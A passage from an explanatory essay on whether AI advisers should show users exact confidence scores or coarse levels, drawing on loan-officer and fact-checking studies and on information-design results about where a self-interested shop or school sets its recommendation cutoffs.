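Offering the exact score on request protects people whose thresholds the designer did not foresee, but it gives up some of the benefit of levels, because a user who has seen the exact score learns nothing more from the level. A coarse buyer who clicks through and sees 0.4 is back in the "medium" category. The designer also can't rely on the people who need the exact score to click. The loan specialists chose poorly, and Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, found that people acting as loan officers undervalued explanations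 of an AI's predictions, even when the explanations complemented what they knew and improved their decisions. Explanations are different from scores, but some people who need the exact score may likewise not ask for it.

### The case for showing the score

Levels discard information that may be useful later. An officer who only approves or denies loans may need to know only whether a score is above 50. If the bank later asks the same officer to set interest rates, the officer will need to charge different rates for scores of 51 and 99 but won't be able to tell them apart. A bank that shows levels on the screen should at least keep the exact scores in its records.

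Better displays also recover only part of the accuracy people lose by overriding a more accurate AI. With the best message, the loan specialists were right 74% of the time, 8 points below the AI alone. Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that law and liability often require a person to make the final decision. Where they don't, it may be better to let the AI decide the cases it is confident about, since this helped more in the fact-checking results than any change in the display.

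Some users will also object to an adviser that withholds a number for their own good. Dreyfuss and Hoong answer that the method involves no deception, since users know the rule and keep the final say, but the exact score was the most popular choice among their participants. The method also makes people follow the AI more often, whether or not its advice is right. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that a two-level message would also be best for getting their fact-checkers to follow the AI, although exact scores are at least as good for accuracy. A company that judges its display by how often users accept the AI's advice could therefore choose two levels even if they don't make users' judgments more accurate.

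The risk is greater when the designer earns money from the user's decision. Suppose scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a rational buyer faces a price of 0.6. An honest shop would recommend products that score at least 0.6, and the buyer would gain 0.08 on average across all products. A shop that wants to maximize sales would put the cut at 0.2. The average recommended product would then score exactly 0.6, so the buyer would buy all of them and gain nothing on average. Sales would double from 40% of products to 80%, even though both shops use two levels and differ only in where they put the cut.

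Requiring simple levels would make such schemes easier to inspect. In *Explainable Information Design*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) study designers who must divide the scale into unbroken intervals and send one message for each. In their example, a school scores 1 when the better of two companies hires a student, 0.9 when the other does, and 0 otherwise. The better company hires students with a given grade if their average mark is at least 80 out of 100, and the other requires an average of at least 40. Marks are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Without the interval rule, the school's best scheme gives an "A" to students with marks above 77.5 or below 2.5, and scores an average of 0.925 per student, compared with 0.92 for a single cut at 80.

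Chen and colleagues prove that a designer limited to intervals can always get at least half of the best payoff possible with the same number of messages, and at least two-thirds if all states are equally likely. So a rule that allowed only intervals would stop schools from hiding weak students among the strong, and would often reduce the schools' payoff only a little. But it would not protect the shop's buyer, because the shop's best scheme already uses only intervals.

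Publishing the success rate of recommended products wouldn't protect the buyer either. The self-interested shop could truthfully report that 60% of them turn out well, which is just enough to justify the price. The buyer would learn more from the lowest score at which the shop recommends a product. A label reading "recommended: at least 20% likely to suit you" would show that the shop had set the cut far below the buyer's threshold.
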